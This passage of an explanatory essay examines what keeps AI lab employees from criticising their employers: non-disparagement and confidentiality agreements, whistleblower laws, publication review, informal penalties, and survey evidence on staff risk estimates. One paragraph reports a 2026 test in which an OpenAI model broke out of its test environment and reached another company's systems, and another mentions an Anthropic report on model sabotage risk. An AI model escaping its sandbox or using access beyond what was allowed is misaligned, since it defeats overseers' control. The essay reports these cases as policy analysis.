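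The agreement also told signatories not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors. The post read this as a ban on anything that might make the company less valuable, including helping to write a strict regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been subject to one of the agreements, thought the post exaggerated the danger and read the clause as a ban on poaching OpenAI's business relationships. The writers weren't persuaded, but they added a note saying they were not lawyers and that Hilton might be right.

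Hilton also doubted that the clause had much effect on policy work, because people in such jobs already avoid disparaging companies so they don't look partisan. Suing one of them would have looked terrible for OpenAI, so the effect depended on how constrained each person felt, and some may never have noticed the clause. Even so, Hilton considered it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to issue the agreements so widely and aggressively.

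Barnes's account supports the view that many signatories took the clause lightly. Barnes had assumed that it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, because a stricter reading seemed absurd, and later got legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. But the 2017 employee who asked for permission to mention the release had signed a similar promise and understood it very differently. A cautious person may obey a clause that no court would uphold, if only because winning a lawsuit is expensive.

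If Hilton is right about the typical signatory, the contract might have cut the rate at which critics speak from 40 per cent to 30, rather than to 5. Silence would then still lower the outsider's estimate from 50 per cent to about 41. Nobody outside can measure the true figure, and others in the thread replied that this was the problem with secret agreements. The public cannot check an official's claim that the promise never influenced their work, even when the claim is true.

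Some former staff spoke out after OpenAI released them from the clause, but Piper noted that the overwhelming majority of those who received the release email made no immediate public comment. Hilton suggested that most people don't want to disparage a former employer or get mixed up in a controversy anyway. If the clause had been the main thing keeping hundreds of critics quiet, a wave of criticism should have followed in the summer of 2024. The limited response suggests that the clause was silencing fewer people than may have signed it. This evidence is weak, though, because the released employees still had confidentiality obligations, and many still needed OpenAI's permission to sell their shares.

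### Anthropic's agreements

Soon after the OpenAI story, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and to keep them secret. He said he knew this from private information and that the company had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive to sign.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the company's behalf, in a comment collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that it had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. He said it had included standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic now thought these terms conflicted with its mission, he wrote, and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that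 Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022, confirmed signing an agreement that explicitly forbade discussing its existence or terms, but thought McCandlish might not have known about it. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic did not deny offering such agreements, and the company released Nanda from the agreement completely. Nanda did not think Anthropic had acted all that badly.

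The number of people who signed is unknown. One person who left in June 2023 had received no such offer, and several current employees said they had signed no such agreement. Companies usually give severance to people they dismiss, so many who resigned may never have seen the clause.

Severance is also much easier to refuse than OpenAI's terms were. Someone who turns it down loses a few weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned, while people leaving OpenAI stood to lose money they had been counting on for years. Companies also have an ordinary business reason for such clauses, because a dismissed employee can tell one side of the story in public and the company often can't reply without revealing private details about that person or their colleagues. A narrower promise would be enough to address this. It could stop people from complaining about their dismissal but let them disclose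 the promise and criticize the company's safety reports years later. Anthropic's hidden clauses still caused the same problem as OpenAI's for outsiders trying to interpret silence, though among fewer people.

### Announcing that you are free

*Non-Disparagement Canaries* asks former OpenAI staff to state publicly that no agreement stops them from criticising the company. The "canaries" are named after a method that some telecommunications companies used because American authorities could force them to hand over customers' data and forbid them to say so. These companies published a statement that they had never received such an order, and could quietly delete it if one came. If two of Ruth's former colleagues say they are free to criticise OpenAI and she says nothing, her silence becomes more noticeable.

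A "canary", a public statement that one is free to speak, costs nothing and needs no change in the law, but it only identifies who may speak and doesn't protect anybody who does. Its absence also proves little, because many people who are free to speak never announce it. One commenter suspected that private contracts, unlike most government orders, could even require people to say something false, and that companies might write future agreements with canaries in mind. Asking people directly works better. Anyone hiring for a job that involves judging AI labs can ask each candidate whether any agreement limits what they can say, and treat a refusal to answer as informative.

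### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hilton and Kokotajlo signed it, as did Nanda, who by then worked at Google DeepMind. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

The letter objects more to confidentiality than to non-disparagement. AI companies know a lot about their systems that nobody else does, and have only weak duties to share it with governments. Employees are among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were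 not yet regulated.

The signatories asked the companies for four commitments. The companies would not make or enforce agreements that barred criticism about risk, or withhold vested money to punish it. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would allow open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

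The last commitment matters most for Ruth's two failed tests. Under the letter's terms, she would first have to report them through her lab's anonymous process. If nothing happened, or if the lab had no such process, she could tell the public, without revealing more than necessary. A company could reasonably object that this lets an employee decide when the process has failed, and a mistaken employee might release something dangerous. The letter implies that the company can reduce that risk by building a process that people trust.

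OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also mentions an anonymous hotline for OpenAI employees to raise concerns. This meets part of the request, but a company that runs its own hotline also decides what happens to the reports.

### What the law protects

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that its policies protected the right to make such disclosures. The following month, two members of Congress asked OpenAI's chief executive about the company's whistleblower protections and whether the federal government would need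 to step in, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024).

Under an SEC rule, no one may impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, whatever that person's contract says. If Ruth's lab had told investors that its model passed every test, she could tell the SEC about the two failures. The rule wouldn't help her if the lab hadn't misled investors, however dangerous the model was. It covers only reports to the SEC, so it wouldn't protect her in either case if she described the failures in a blog post.

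Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced AI models cannot use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers who can act on it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed this protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but an engineer who fixes training runs probably would not.

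The danger must also be very large, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Ruth could report the two failed tests if they showed that a model could help make a biological weapon. But if they showed that it sometimes encouraged a distressed user to commit suicide, she might have no protection under this part of the law, because each case would harm only one person. SB 53 also may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft federal law that would override state AI laws.

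The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed. Companies could not force disputes into arbitration, where the public cannot see them. The defence bill version would also cover contractors.

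Sayidali and colleagues give an example of the gap it would fill. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned a government body, because at that point no one may have broken any law.

The Act protects reports made to the government or within the company, so it would not protect someone who went straight to a journalist. Proving retaliation would also remain difficult. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

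Congress has been slow to act. In September 2026, a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and independent audits in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition listed whistleblower protections among "other important measures" outside its minimum demands. At the start of October, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled.

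European law gives more protection to people who speak to the public. The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to people who report breaches of the Act. If Ruth worked in Paris and her lab had illegally hidden the two failed tests from regulators, she could report this to the authorities. If they did nothing within the time limit, or if she reasonably believed that the public was in imminent danger, she could go to the press, and her lab could not use her confidentiality agreement to punish her. But the directive protects reports of lawbreaking, so it would not cover a danger that the rules allow. It would also do little for a researcher employed in San Francisco, where much of the work takes place.

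None of these laws is mainly about opinions like Ruth's that a published report is too thin. Her freedom to say so publicly depends on her lab not having a non-disparagement clause, or on a court refusing to enforce one.

### What the labs promise now

OpenAI's May 2024 promise protects that kind of opinion for most former employees. It does not cover people with mutual non-disparagement agreements, and it does not change confidentiality obligations. OpenAI has since published its policy on raising concerns, which recognises staff's right to report to government agencies.

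In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It also promised that any non-disparagement clause it did offer would let people disclose that the clause existed. These commitments protect criticism about safety and address the problem of hidden agreements. They give less protection to people who criticise the company for other reasons, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy.

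Anthropic also has an anonymous line for reporting breaches of that policy. In 2024, a staff member explained that reports went through an outside platform to the officer in charge of the policy, then McCandlish. Employees who didn't trust the officer could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei. A reader pointed out that this would be awkward for anyone with a concern about her brother, the chief executive, and the staff member agreed to suggest another director. Anonymity also has limits, since sometimes only one person could have written a particular report.

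Barnes favoured an idea of Paul Christiano's that would let the public see some of this internal disagreement. A lab would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of capability until it had a particular safeguard. Employees could then anonymously attach corrections, which the lab would have to display next to the statement. They would not need to resign, find a lawyer or publish secrets. If the system were safe enough that 80 per cent of people with serious criticisms used it, an employee's silence would lower a 50 per cent chance that they had such criticisms to about 17 per cent.

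## Employer review, informal penalties and self-censorship

Many researchers and lab employees, including Barnes, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI labs beyond a small circle of people they trusted. In 2024 Barnes ranked the reasons, putting confidentiality agreements first, then the informal powers that labs have over people who deal with them, and then researchers' wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners. Barnes did not think that non-disparagement clauses were the main reason.

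This is one insider's ranking, based on experience, and Barnes's job may have influenced it. METR needs labs' permission to test their models, so its staff have more reason than most to notice how labs treat people who annoy them. A junior engineer might have ranked fear of dismissal first.

Suppose Ruth still works at her lab and wants to publish her opinion that its safety report is too thin. Even if no contract forbids this, she may need her employer's approval to publish the post, and she would then have to keep working there.

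### Clearing a paper

In *publication review*, an employer checks research or personal writing before it appears. A reviewer might notice that a researcher's draft gives away a training method or explains too clearly how to misuse a model. But the reviewer can also ask the researcher to cut a paragraph because it would bring the employer bad publicity.

DeepMind and OpenAI gave researchers a good deal of freedom until about 2022, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side. As the companies began selling products, they restricted what staff could publish and post online. One former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checking papers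 and blog posts for unflattering implications. Comments from outside the research team were mostly about how the work would look and rarely about whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

The anonymous employee added that review affects which projects people start, since few want to spend months on something they may not be able to publish. This can distort the published record more than the reviewers' own decisions do, even if every published paper is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's researchers would write 20 reassuring papers and 20 alarming ones. Reviewers approve 90 per cent of the reassuring papers and half of the alarming ones, so the lab publishes 18 and 10, and 64 per cent of its papers are reassuring. If researchers respond by abandoning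 half of the alarming projects before starting, the lab publishes 18 and 5, and the share rises to 78 per cent. The reviewers now reject 7 out of 30 papers instead of 12 out of 40, so they appear to have become more lenient.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

The clearest public conflict over publication review between 2015 and 2022 was at Google. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team. In autumn 2020 they and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, submitted a paper called "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to a conference. It argued that training large language models used a lot of energy, that the models picked up prejudices from internet text, and that their fluent writing could fool people into thinking the models understood what they wrote. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

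In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had raised the objections, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions for removing the names, she would arrange a date to leave. She also complained to an internal mailing list about how the company had treated her and about its diversity efforts. On 2 December, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of her message to the list were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

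Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the conference's deadline, although Google required two weeks. He said the reviewers then found that it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Some of Gebru's colleagues replied that Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule. One Google researcher wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review.

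Dean may have been right about the missing research, but authors usually fix such gaps by adding references, and the conference accepted the paper. The reason Gebru lost her job is less clear, because although the paper started the dispute, she had also offered to leave and had criticised the company to a large group of colleagues. The case is stronger evidence that Google was willing to keep its employees' names off a critical paper than that it would fire someone for writing one.

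Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to press reports, she had been using a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts could be true. An employee who suspects retaliation needs documents to prove it, and collecting them can break the employer's rules.

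Reuters reported on 23 December 2020 that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review that year. It required researchers to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A manager told researchers writing one paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

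That paper was about aligning recommender systems, which choose what people see online, with human values, so its subject was close to AI safety. According to Reuters, a draft raised concerns that these systems could spread disinformation and increase political polarisation, while the published version said they could promote accurate information and fairness. Without the leak, readers of the published version would not have known about the change. Someone like Ruth is probably more likely to face this kind of editing than a public dismissal.

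### Corporate capture

Gebru's field, AI ethics, mostly studied harm that existing products were doing, such as discrimination and surveillance, while safety researchers worried more about losing control of future systems. In 2020, a paper warning that some later AI might kill everyone did not make any existing product look bad, and might even have made the company's technology sound impressive. A paper showing that a search engine's language model had absorbed racial prejudice gave customers and regulators an immediate reason to complain. Google therefore had a stronger commercial reason to restrict Gebru than a lab had to restrict Ruth at the time. This difference has shrunk now that safety researchers test products with huge numbers of users.

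Some scholars argued that technology companies were also influencing researchers they did not employ. In "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's funding of scientists. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They did not compare the findings of funded and unfunded researchers, so they did not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

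Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise a staff walkout at Google in 2018, argued in "The Steep Cost of Capture" (2021) that academics depend on a few companies even if they never accept a grant, because those companies own the computing power and data that modern AI research needs. She compared this with the American military's influence over science during the Cold War. The essay relies on history and on cases such as Gebru's. Its account of the incentives is plausible, but it doesn't measure their effect. If Whittaker is right, Ruth might have to stay on good terms with her lab after moving to a university, because her research would still need its models.

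### From Brundage to the economists

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, gave a more moderate account of publication review when he left in October 2024. He said so many people now checked the company's publications, from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he considered important. He thought it reasonable for a company to impose some limits, but OpenAI's had become too much for him. He had helped write several versions of the policy, so he was partly criticising his own work and had less reason than most to exaggerate.

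Five months later, Brundage publicly accused OpenAI of "rewriting" its history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he objected to a company post suggesting that OpenAI had been needlessly cautious about GPT-2, a language model it released in stages in 2019. Brundage, who had taken part in those release decisions, thought the post made safety concerns sound alarmist and would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted on them. He said that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking why the post had been written that way. Presumably he would have asked his colleagues, and the public might never have heard about his objection.

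A similar dispute involved OpenAI's economists. In December 2025, Wired reported that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left in September, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was itself putting AI into the world. OpenAI also said that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its research.

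Kwon's position is reasonable for a company deciding how to spend its money. It is less reassuring for people who use the research, because they can't see which findings OpenAI decided not to pursue. The case also suggests that review isn't specific to AI safety, since economists who studied jobs faced it when their results became awkward for the business, as Gebru had at Google.

### What a lab can withhold

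Barnes's second category is informal powers. At the mild end, a lab might become a little less enthusiastic about working with a critic. It might also enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against the critic, dismiss the critic's colleagues or make their lives harder, or lie to other employees about the critic's behaviour. Barnes gave these as examples of what labs could do and did not describe particular incidents.

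A lab can selectively enforce the confidentiality agreements its staff have already signed. If most staff share confidential details about their work with friends at other companies, most have broken those agreements, and a manager can choose whom to punish.

Milder penalties are hard to recognise. Suppose Ruth publishes a criticism of her lab in March, and in June the lab leaves her off the small team that will test its next model. Her manager may be punishing her, or may have wanted someone with different skills. Ruth can't tell which, and neither can the colleagues who read her post and noticed she was left off. Several of them might keep their own criticisms to themselves, even if no one meant to punish her.

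People can feel this fear even when they have little to lose. In a 2025 discussion, someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, which was stronger at OpenAI. Looking back, they often saw nothing concrete to fear. For a time they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but they were still scared of doing anything that might make people angry enough to fire them. Financial worries don't easily explain that fear, so selling shares or building up savings might not have removed it.

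Savings would not protect Ruth's colleagues either. If her post makes managers suspicious of the whole safety team, a junior researcher who had nothing to do with it may lose computing time or a promotion. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, worried in the same discussion that if safety researchers caused public relations trouble, senior managers might come to see them all as "radical troublemakers" and stop taking their advice. Nanda thought this had probably happened to some extent already, after several waves of departures from OpenAI and the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

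Unlike a selfish employee, Ruth might care about losing influence at the lab, because she took the job to make it safer. The more influence she thinks her team has, the more she believes she would risk by speaking out. This argument for staying quiet may be correct in a particular case, but it is also very convenient, since she can nearly always tell herself to save her influence for the next big decision.

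### A defence that Altman read first

In August 2022, while still at OpenAI, Hilton published a post correcting what he saw as common misconceptions about the company. Altman and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft. Hilton disclosed their review and wrote that he had chosen to write the post and that the views were his own.

In the post, Hilton conceded a good deal to OpenAI's critics. By his rough count, OpenAI had 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI. Most of the company's interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, had stopped when Anthropic's founders left. Hilton thought OpenAI should put more effort into alignment. He guessed that, if forced to choose between speeding up and slowing down its capabilities work,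 he would slow it down, but he was very unsure.

But he also argued that OpenAI's leaders cared about existential risk, that its alignment work was far more than a token effort, and that the company was a great place to work on reducing the risk. Critics called this *safetywashing*, which means making a company look more committed to safety than it is. One reader asked why leaders who took the danger seriously would keep building the technology that caused it.

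Another reader objected to a true but misleading statement. Hilton had written that four of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team at the time of the split were still there, and that none of the seven had gone to Anthropic. The reader replied that many employees in engineering and other roles had also joined OpenAI because they cared about safety, and that a substantial number of them had left with Dario Amodei. Hilton added a note saying that his statement alone did not give a complete picture, and that the split was more complicated than he was able to explain.

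Others complained that OpenAI was ignoring dangers that would show no warning signs until it was too late. Hilton answered that OpenAI's leaders had considered most of these arguments and come to different conclusions.

The executives' effect on the post is hard to judge. They evidently did not remove everything unflattering, since the post said the company's priorities were wrong. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left OpenAI and criticised it, also gave feedback on the draft. But readers could not see what Hilton had cut, or what he had never written because he knew Altman would read it. Asking the chief executive to check a post about his own company is a good way to catch factual mistakes, but the result is poor evidence of what an employee would say in his absence.

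### Outsiders who wanted to keep their access

Replying to Hilton's post, Adam Scholl observed that people who worried about AI criticised OpenAI far more harshly in private than in public. Many of them had never worked there, but they feared losing access to the company and any influence they had over it.

This is one person's impression, and people are often ruder in private about everything, but it fits other evidence. In the August 2020 LessWrong discussion of OpenAI, the former MIRI employee who recommended working there pointed out that the people closest to the company knew the most about it but would probably be the most careful about what they said. This person added that it would be easy to name three OpenAI researchers who were reducing the risk from AI, but very difficult to name three who were increasing it. Because people mostly keep their criticism of individuals private but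 publish their praise, someone who relies on public comments will think better of the lab than people close to it do.

Scholl's observation also makes it harder to measure how a lab job affects people's speech. Suppose 60 per cent of the worried people outside a lab would criticise it if they felt free to, but the wish to stay on good terms with it reduces that to 20 per cent. If 10 per cent of worried employees criticise the lab, the job appears to reduce criticism by 10 percentage points. The lab's total effect on its employees' speech might be closer to 50 points, but comparing the two groups would miss most of it because the outsiders are holding back too.

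### The wish to stay neutral

Barnes's third force, the wish to be seen as a neutral expert, comes partly from researchers themselves. An evaluator who tests models for several companies may be more useful to a government if nobody can dismiss the results as campaigning. Ruth may also prefer running experiments to arguing with strangers online. If she has no interest in advocacy, we can infer little about her lab from her silence.

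A researcher who praises good safety reports and says nothing about bad ones may feel neutral, but is helping the companies. If Ruth would happily tell a journalist that one report was thorough, she should be equally willing to say that another was thin. A more consistent approach would be to assess every lab by the same standards, chosen in advance, and publish all the results, so that a bad one looked less like an attack. Publishing a bad result would still take some courage if the evaluator needed the lab's permission to test its next model.

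### Statements that employees could dispute

Christiano proposed the idea of marked company statements on his own blog in February 2018, when he worked at OpenAI. The idea, which Barnes favoured, could get around several of these pressures. Outsiders have little reason to trust a lab's promises, but many people inside the company would know if one was false.

The chance that someone objects to a false statement depends heavily on how many people know it is false. Suppose ten employees know that a marked statement is false, and each has a 20 per cent chance of objecting. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If fear reduces each person's chance to 1 per cent, the figure falls to about 10 per cent. In practice the ten would probably not decide independently, because they would share the same worries about being caught. But the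 system could work well even if most employees were too timid to use it.

The system has some weaknesses. A lab could leave its most doubtful claims unmarked, and employees might reveal trade secrets in their objections or use the system to settle scores. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders gives the example of an employee who uses a company's invitation to discuss its safety work to complain about her manager instead. Showing how many employees had objected would help readers judge whether one person was mistaken or dozens were alarmed.

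No lab seems to have adopted the idea. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could make claims that others can check, noted that employees could play "an important role in identifying unethical or unsafe practices". The 2024 open letter requested an anonymous process that would send concerns to the board and outside bodies, whereas Christiano's would send them to the public. The letter's process is better for confidential evidence, since experts could examine it without publishing it, but the public would learn nothing unless one of the recipients acted.

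In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, together with a review by one of its internal teams. Outsiders could see where employees disagreed with the company's reasoning, but the reviewers were not anonymous, and the company had chosen both the subject and the team.

### A call to speak, and the replies

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Bagiński and Buteau addressed people who had joined labs to make AI safer but thought the race between the companies was unacceptably dangerous. They urged them to say so publicly and to support a ban on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. They thought lab employees should at least explain that a saner world would not build such systems until it knew how to do so safely.

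Several lab employees commented publicly on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. Leo Gao of OpenAI said he had been "repeatedly loud and explicit" in calling it really bad to race to build superintelligence before knowing how to stop it from killing everyone. An OpenAI colleague opposed a ban or a pause but supported Gao's speaking out, and thought it was important for labs to have a culture where staff felt free to do so. Another OpenAI employee, who worked on capabilities, thought there was only a tiny chance that AI would kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades, but would support banning dangerous forms of superintelligence in advance.

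Someone doing capabilities work at Anthropic went further than Gao, calling the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". They thought, with about 70 per cent confidence, that halting all progress in AI capabilities for a few decades would be a substantial improvement. They regularly expressed such views inside Anthropic and had not suffered much socially for it, though they did not expect the same to be true at other labs. They thought their own work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence.

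These replies show that people could say such things and keep their jobs, at least for a while. They are much weaker evidence of how many employees wanted to speak and didn't, because a public request for criticism attracts people who are already comfortable giving it. Most of the replies also criticised the world's approach or the race as a whole, which is easier than saying that one's own manager approved a release too early.

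Nanda declined to make the statements that Bagiński and Buteau wanted, mainly because a ban seemed politically unrealistic and more gradual measures looked more promising. Nanda argued that a public statement by a safety researcher would either go unnoticed or annoy people at the lab and reduce the researcher's influence there. Nanda asked readers who suspected corruption to "remember that disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis", and doubted that more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, would publicly ask for every lab to be shut down.

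Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought that even 12 respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. He argued that policymakers look to the labs for signs of danger, and that if employees sound cheerful in public because they expect no one to stop the race, policymakers will conclude that it doesn't need to be stopped. This would make the employees' pessimism self-fulfilling.

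The two also disagreed about interviews. Nanda described in detail how a large company controls them. Its communications department decides who may speak to journalists or appear on podcasts, and often requires the right to edit the recording. Podcasts usually accept this because they want to interview other employees later. An employee who says something inflammatory might get a warning or lose permission to do interviews. Nanda thought a company might fire someone, but only if they repeatedly went on prominent podcasts against instructions and created bad publicity.

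Under these rules, Nanda tried to say only true things and avoided subjects where nothing worthwhile could be said. Nanda advised people to assume that anyone representing a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind, and admitted that viewers of Nanda's own recent podcast interview who didn't know this might draw the wrong conclusions. Soares found the arrangement much more troubling. He wanted researchers to mention in passing that the situation was crazy and that stopping would be better, not to spend two hours denouncing their employers. If a lab withdrew permission for that, he thought, its safety researchers were helping to make a reckless project look respectable and would probably do more good elsewhere.

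Nanda is probably right that large companies normally behave this way, and that a cautious press office is little evidence of whether the engineers are careful. But Soares has the better argument about the effect on the public. Most listeners don't know which subjects a researcher has agreed to avoid, and a podcast host could tell them at the start if the guest's employer had the right to edit the recording. Soares also suggested that a researcher who received a warning should challenge it openly inside the company, since a press officer might have issued it out of habit. The response would show whether senior managers agreed with the restriction.

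By September 2026, it had become easier to speak about the general danger because some of the labs' own leaders were doing so. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped how serious the stakes are. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly supported Coxon's warning. Hubinger wrote that people at the company really believed AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Coxon, who was leaving, made the more specific charge that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly".

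## Changed minds or changed membership: what the evidence can show

Two estimates attributed to Evan Hubinger can't show whether working at Anthropic made him less worried about AI. In 2026, after several years at the company, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which might suggest that a lab job does little to calm a worried researcher. But in the LessWrong thread *No one in the industry seems to think they are writing their own death warrant*, a commenter writing after Hubinger had joined Anthropic recalled that he had been at 80 per cent about a year before, which makes him look much calmer now. The two figures are hard to compare because "more than 10" includes 80, the 2026 figure covers only extinction within ten years, and the commenter did not explain exactly what Hubinger had been estimating.

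Comparing whole groups of people is even harder, because people join and leave them.

### How an average can fall by itself

Suppose a lab has 100 staff. Fifty put the risk of catastrophe at 40 per cent and 50 put it at 10 per cent, so the average is 25 per cent. After a dispute over a product launch, 25 of the more worried people resign. The average among the remaining 75 is 20 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. If the lab replaces those who left with people who put the risk at 10 per cent, the average drops to 17.5 per cent. If the 25 who resigned start a rival lab, the average there is 40 per cent, and someone comparing the two labs might wrongly conclude that working at them caused the difference.

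Hiring can create a gap between the beliefs of lab researchers and outsiders before anyone starts work. Suppose 100 qualified people put the risk from AI at 40 per cent and another 100 put it at 10 per cent. If 20 of the more worried group and 60 of the less worried group accept lab jobs, the average estimate is 17.5 per cent among the 80 who join and 30 per cent among the 120 who stay outside.

An observer could easily mistake a belief that a researcher brought to an AI lab for one formed there. According to *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah gave a 90 per cent chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention when he was a fifth-year doctoral student at Berkeley. He expected AI to develop fairly gradually and researchers to fix safety problems as they arose. He later joined DeepMind as a safety researcher, and a colleague who met him there might have wrongly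 attributed his optimism to the job.

Selection may also explain differences between labs. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were locked in a race (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so worried people have had more reason to apply there.

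Real learning makes the cause of a change in the average even harder to identify. Suppose the 25 worried people who stayed at the first lab see a safety method work better than they expected in an experiment, and lower their estimates from 40 per cent to 30. The average among the 75 then falls from 20 per cent to about 16.7. An outsider who knows only that the lab's average fell from 25 per cent to 16.7 can't tell that resignations caused 5 points of the fall, the experiment caused the rest, and social pressure caused none of it.

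### Surveys that included lab staff

*Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports the best survey from the period. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent the survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied (38 per cent). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was 40 per cent and the median 30, but answers varied a great deal between employers.

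| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| No employer given | 45% | 35% |

In the survey, OpenAI's staff were far less worried than MIRI's, as critics of lab jobs would expect. But people usually join MIRI because they already think the problem is extremely hard, and once there they work with others who agree. The survey can't show how much of the 60-point gap comes from who joined each organisation and how much from the effect of working there.

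OpenAI's figures also come from very few people. Only 27 respondents named an employer, and five of those worked at MIRI, so OpenAI's staff were only some of the other 22. Nobody said they worked at DeepMind. The survey took place soon after a group of safety-minded people had left OpenAI, so it missed what they would have said as employees.

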